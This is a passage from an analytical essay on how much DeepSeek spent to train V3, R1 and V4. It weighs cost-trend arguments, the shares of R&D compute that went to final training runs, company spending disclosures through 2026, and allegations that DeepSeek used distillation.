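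Some news outlets nevertheless presented the cost of the fleet as the cost of the model. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025) gives the training cost as $1.3 billion instead of $6 million, and attributes that figure, the lower total for the servers, to SemiAnalysis. Comparing either server total with the $40 million for GPT-4 would make DeepSeek seem to have spent far more than OpenAI, but only because the server totals cover a whole company's hardware and the GPT-4 figure covers a single run's share. A fair comparison would set DeepSeek's fleet against all the hardware OpenAI owned or rented.

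The estimate is hard to check because SemiAnalysis reserves its detailed analysis of the chips for paying customers and DeepSeek has not confirmed the totals. Patel and colleagues were most confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. Even this lower bound shows that V3 came from a well-funded company with many more chips than the final run needed.

### The falling cost of a given capability

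A better reply to the objection considers what the trend measures. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the week after R1's release, Amodei distinguished the cost of reaching a given level of ability, which falls each year, from spending on the most capable models, which rises.

He gave an example with invented numbers, in which a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. If researchers then find a method that doubles efficiency, a model that solves 40% costs only $5 million. A developer could save $5 million, or keep spending $10 million and, on the same curve, solve about 46%. Amodei argued that developers nearly always choose the better model because greater intelligence is worth so much to them, so efficiency gains tend to raise spending.

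Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim similarly distinguished two effects of efficiency gains in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). A company with few chips can recreate an existing ability, and companies with hundreds of thousands of chips can build something more powerful. The first effect can happen quickly. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

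If this is right, V3 and Epoch's trend are compatible, because they concern different costs. But V3 might still have cost less than the usual rate of decline would predict, so Amodei estimated what that rate implied. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the American models it resembled, so it should have cost about a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models, by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. On the existing trend, then, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as they did.

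For the American side of the comparison, Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and he concluded that V3 was on trend at best. His own dates make the result less clear, because elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap between V3 and comparable American models at 7–10 months. Over that time, costs that fall fourfold a year would fall by a factor of 2.2–3.2, or 4.5–6.3 after doubling to account for V3's weaker performance.

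| If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost | Expected cost of V3, at one-eighth | Expected cost of V3, with a gap of 7–10 months |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.5 million | $3.1–4.5 million |
| $30 million | $3.8 million | $4.7–6.7 million |
| $50 million | $6.3 million | $7.9–11.1 million |

DeepSeek's $5.6 million falls in the middle of these results. V3 could have cost somewhat more or somewhat less than the trend predicts, and Amodei did not say whether his figure for Sonnet was an amortized cost or a rental price.

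The doubling for V3's weaker performance is open to dispute. V3 matched Sonnet in DeepSeek's own tests, while Amodei said Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. Without the doubling, and if Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about half what the trend predicts over a gap of 7–10 months. At Amodei's rate, that would put DeepSeek about six months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI, by contrast, guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

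The fourfold rate matters more. Amodei wrote that it was a guess, and it is well above the 1.68 times a year that his team estimated in 2020 for algorithms alone. At that older rate, if Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost $10–11 million, even with the doubling, and DeepSeek would have done much better than the trend. But other estimates are closer to Amodei's. Lin and Heim wrote that algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months and that hardware doubles its performance per dollar every two years. Together these rates cut the cost of a given capability to a quarter each year. Patel and colleagues cited a fourfold gain from algorithms alone, which would make V3 even less surprising.

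Amodei also had an interest in the answer. As chief executive of Anthropic, he was selling models that competed with DeepSeek's and raising money to train larger ones. His essay's main purpose was to defend American export controls on chips, a case that is stronger if chips still matter and DeepSeek's success was predictable. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. On the other hand, he did not dispute DeepSeek's $6 million figure, and his admission that a leading American model had cost only tens of millions made V3's cost look less remarkable.

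Amodei's calculation counters the claim that V3 changed the economics of training, but it does not show that investors will keep paying for larger runs. He argued that they will because more capable models are so valuable, and he predicted that American and Chinese companies would soon use DeepSeek's methods in training runs costing billions of dollars. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's models had already pushed up the price of H100s and H200s, which suggests that cheaper AI was increasing demand for chips. But that demand could have come from customers running the models rather than from developers paying for larger training runs.

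## What the spending data of 2025 and 2026 showed

During the debate of January 2025, outsiders had little data on how AI companies divided their computing between final training runs and everything else. A year later, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their listing documents disclosed what they had spent on computing for research and development (R&D).

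### Final runs as a share of R&D

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these totals with the cost of the companies' final runs. Neither company had published that cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the training compute of the models each had released. They shifted the period by one quarter because a company pays for training some months before a release. They then priced the compute at H800 rental rates. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with varying assumptions, mostly chip speeds of 15–35% of peak and prices of $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's 2025 estimate.

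| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

The estimates of how much R&D spending went to final training runs are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its R&D total includes fees to outside providers but not the company's own hardware. Even so, final runs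 account for a minority of the spending at all three companies.

This supports the reply that $5.6 million was a small part of what DeepSeek spent. If V3's final run had made up the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at MiniMax, DeepSeek's total R&D compute would have cost $25 million. The total would be $45 million at Z.ai's share and $58 million at OpenAI's. Epoch's 2024 multiplier for experiments, 1.2 to 4, gives only $7 million to $22 million.

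The higher range is an illustration, and DeepSeek may have spent much less or much more. The 2024 multiplier was meant to cover the work behind a single model, but a company-wide total also includes work that contributed nothing to that model, such as MiniMax's experiments on video. The share also depends on timing, because a company that finishes a large run that year will have a higher share than one that spends the year experimenting.

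GPT-4's cost needs the same correction. At OpenAI's share, its rental-price cost of $78 million becomes about $810 million of R&D compute, fourteen times the corresponding figure for V3. GPT-4 is still six times as expensive under the combination least favorable to DeepSeek, which uses OpenAI's share for V3 and MiniMax's for GPT-4.

### DeepSeek's later figures

DeepSeek first gave a training cost for R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero, an earlier version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 hours, on 512 chips for a little over eight days. R1 itself took 41,000, and preparing example answers took 5,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out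 that this excludes the cost of the base model, V3. Including V3, the total is $5.9 million.

Epoch AI's estimate of $1 million for R1's extra training was more than three times the actual cost. Epoch AI had assumed that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts at each, or about 65,000 answers. The R1 paper describes the same kind of training on a smaller model, with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, or 512 answers. If R1-Zero's settings were similar, Epoch AI overestimated the number of answers about a hundredfold. In that case, it must also have greatly overestimated how efficiently the chips ran, which partly offset the first error.

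The $294,000 has the same narrow scope as V3's figure. DeepSeek says it first tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s, but the cost table doesn't include those experiments.

Figures for the whole company emerged in August 2026. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cites two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances. According to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($167 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026. The totals include renting servers and buying chips and other equipment. DeepSeek had not responded to a request for comment. (The summary box of 黄 (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, places the 11 billion yuan in 2025, but the article itself gives 2026.)

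DeepSeek's revenue for those seven months was 475 million yuan and its net loss was 715 million, so unless it had large income from other sources, its expenses were only about 1.2 billion yuan. Most of the 11 billion yuan probably went on equipment, whose cost a company spreads over several years in its accounts. That makes the figure closer to an acquisition cost than to a training cost. 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) also warns against calculating DeepSeek's losses by comparing the spending directly with revenue.

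These figures don't show whether SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate of $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers was right, because that estimate covers hardware built up over several years, and High-Flyer's purchases may not appear in DeepSeek's accounts. With the $167 million it spent in 2025, DeepSeek could have added at most about 6,000 chips at SemiAnalysis's average of about $27,000 each, and fewer if some of the money went to rent. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek spent about as much as SemiAnalysis had estimated for the entire fleet.

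### The trend after 2024

The most expensive model in Epoch's cost table is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at $500 million. Starting from GPT-4, the trend implies

$40 million × 2.4^2.33 ≈ $310 million.

Grok 4's estimated cost is slightly above the $480 million implied by the upper end of Epoch's interval for the growth rate. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, so it is consistent with the trend but can't confirm it. Grok 4's cost and compute were both about 150 times V3's. The amortized cost of both models was roughly $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP.

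Training costs rose unevenly. In July 2024, the most expensive model in Epoch AI's table was Llama 3.1-405B, at $50 million, while the trend implied about $130 million. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained more expensive models in that period that are missing from the table. But when the skeptics wrote in January 2025, the highest estimate in the table had risen by only a quarter in almost two years. It then rose tenfold within a year, with Grok 4.

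If costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from Grok 4's $500 million, they passed $1 billion in spring 2026. Epoch's table has no model later than Grok 4, but company budgets allow a rough check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that R&D took about half of its compute in 2025. The table below assumes that this split holds in 2026 and that final training runs take 9.6% of R&D compute throughout.

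| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $8 billion | $25 billion |
| All final runs together | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.4 billion |

On these assumptions, a single run would pass $1 billion in 2026 if it took a little over two-fifths of the $2.4 billion for final runs, which is quite plausible. However, OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips, so these are rental-price costs, which Epoch found to be about twice as high as amortized costs. Epoch extrapolated amortized costs, and a run with an amortized cost of $1 billion would cost about $2 billion at rental prices, which is most of the total for final runs.

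Anthropic's most expensive training run in 2025 probably cost less than $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year. If final training runs made up the same shares of R&D compute spending that Denain and Wu found, all of Anthropic's final runs together cost $0.4–0.9 billion.

The budgets are clearer evidence on the prediction that investors would stop paying. During 2025, the year of the DeepSeek shock, OpenAI's computing capacity rose from the equivalent of about 390,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Customers also paid heavily for the leading models despite cheap competition. Anthropic earned $11.5 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to 智东西, against DeepSeek's $71 million in seven months. Anthropic also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, to rise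 from 40% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the price war that Marcus had expected to damage its profits.

Anthropic's expenses exceeded its revenue by about $5 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the growth in training costs still depended partly on investors willing to fund losses.

### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released preview versions of two V4 models on April 24, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes both as mixtures of experts. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 32 trillion training tokens. The paper's description of the training setup omits the GPU-hours and cost that the V3 report included.

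The usual formula gives V4-Pro's pre-training compute as

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

almost three times V3's. At V3's rental-price cost per operation, V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million. This is only a rough guide, because DeepSeek may have used different chips and the formula ignores post-training, which was much more elaborate than V3's.

If the cost per operation stayed the same, DeepSeek's spending on its largest final training run grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year between V3 and V4, nearly as fast as Epoch's trend. V4-Pro would then be about as far below the trend line as V3 was. DeepSeek became more efficient and used the gains to train a bigger model, as Amodei had argued developers would.

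V4 also provides evidence that was not available in January 2025 on whether DeepSeek's approach still improves with more compute. The table shows the models' percentage scores before post-training.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
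| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

V4-Flash beats V3.2, which has the same basic design as V3, on most of DeepSeek's tests with less compute. This is the kind of algorithmic progress the skeptics emphasized. But V4-Pro, with nearly four times the compute of V4-Flash, scores higher still on most tests. The largest gain is in factual recall, where its greater number of parameters probably helps too. The extra compute made little difference on tests where the smaller models already scored near the maximum. These results contradict the strongest version of the objection, which depends on the claim that spending more on the same design brings little improvement.

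DeepSeek acknowledges that V4-Pro is slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, and estimates that it trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Decoder notes in *Deepseek V4 is a good-enough model for almost nothing* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already released GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 when V4-Pro came out. V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5.

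### Whether followers can catch up cheaply

The skeptics' best remaining evidence is that DeepSeek's R1 followed o1, the OpenAI model it resembled, within months and at such a low training cost. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at ten times as much, though Epoch AI calls the o1 figure speculative. At the fourfold annual fall in costs that Amodei assumed, a six-month delay would account for only a factor of two. If the o1 figure is roughly right, DeepSeek saved far more than the delay explains.

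One possible explanation is that followers can skip the experiments a leading company runs, in which it tries many ideas to find the few that work. They can learn what worked from publications, departing employees or the finished model. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

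If such savings were large, followers would spend a higher share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu tested this with the three companies they studied. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and they consider the evidence too weak to decide. Both Chinese companies still spent most of their R&D compute on other work, so whatever they learned from the leaders did not remove their need to experiment. Leaders can also copy, especially from companies that publish their models, as DeepSeek does.

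Followers can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is usually called distillation. Epoch AI considers this the most promising of the shortcuts and guesses that it reduces compute several-fold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. The savings also shrink as the gap between teacher and student widens. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scores 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scores 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scores 28.9%.

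Epoch AI doubts that all these methods together make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but does not rule it out, particularly if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

American companies and officials accuse DeepSeek of relying on distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare reported that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, leaving fewer than 3 million for DeepSeek and the other companies.

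In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged in a joint advisory that DeepSeek had run organized distillation campaigns since at least 2024 to train V3 and R1. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also object that the $5.6 million excludes the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained this way.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the targets. All four came out after December 2024, so they could have contributed only to DeepSeek models later than the original V3. Variants of GPT-4, also on the list, were available early enough to have contributed to the original.

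Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". In documents published with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers had already denied that R1's success depended on its rivals' outputs. Osmonbekov also quotes an analyst who credits Chinese companies' cheaper methods of processing long texts. V4 uses such methods, though they mainly reduce the cost of running a model.

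Adding the price of distilled data would probably change V3's cost very little. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1 into another model. These would cost $240,000 at o1's early 2025 list price of $60 per million. The much larger omission would be what OpenAI and others spent to develop the models that produced the data. To the extent that DeepSeek relied on distillation, its low costs depended on that spending. A company that relies on distillation can reduce the leaders' profits but cannot overtake them by that method alone.

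DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in June 2026, its first round of outside funding, and by August was seeking the same amount again. Ma reported in *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure* that the company was also recruiting engineers in August to build large data centers. In November, Stan (2026) quoted DeepSeek's founder in *China’s AI financing gap*: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Stan also cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that China is building AI infrastructure at only 15–20% of the American level.
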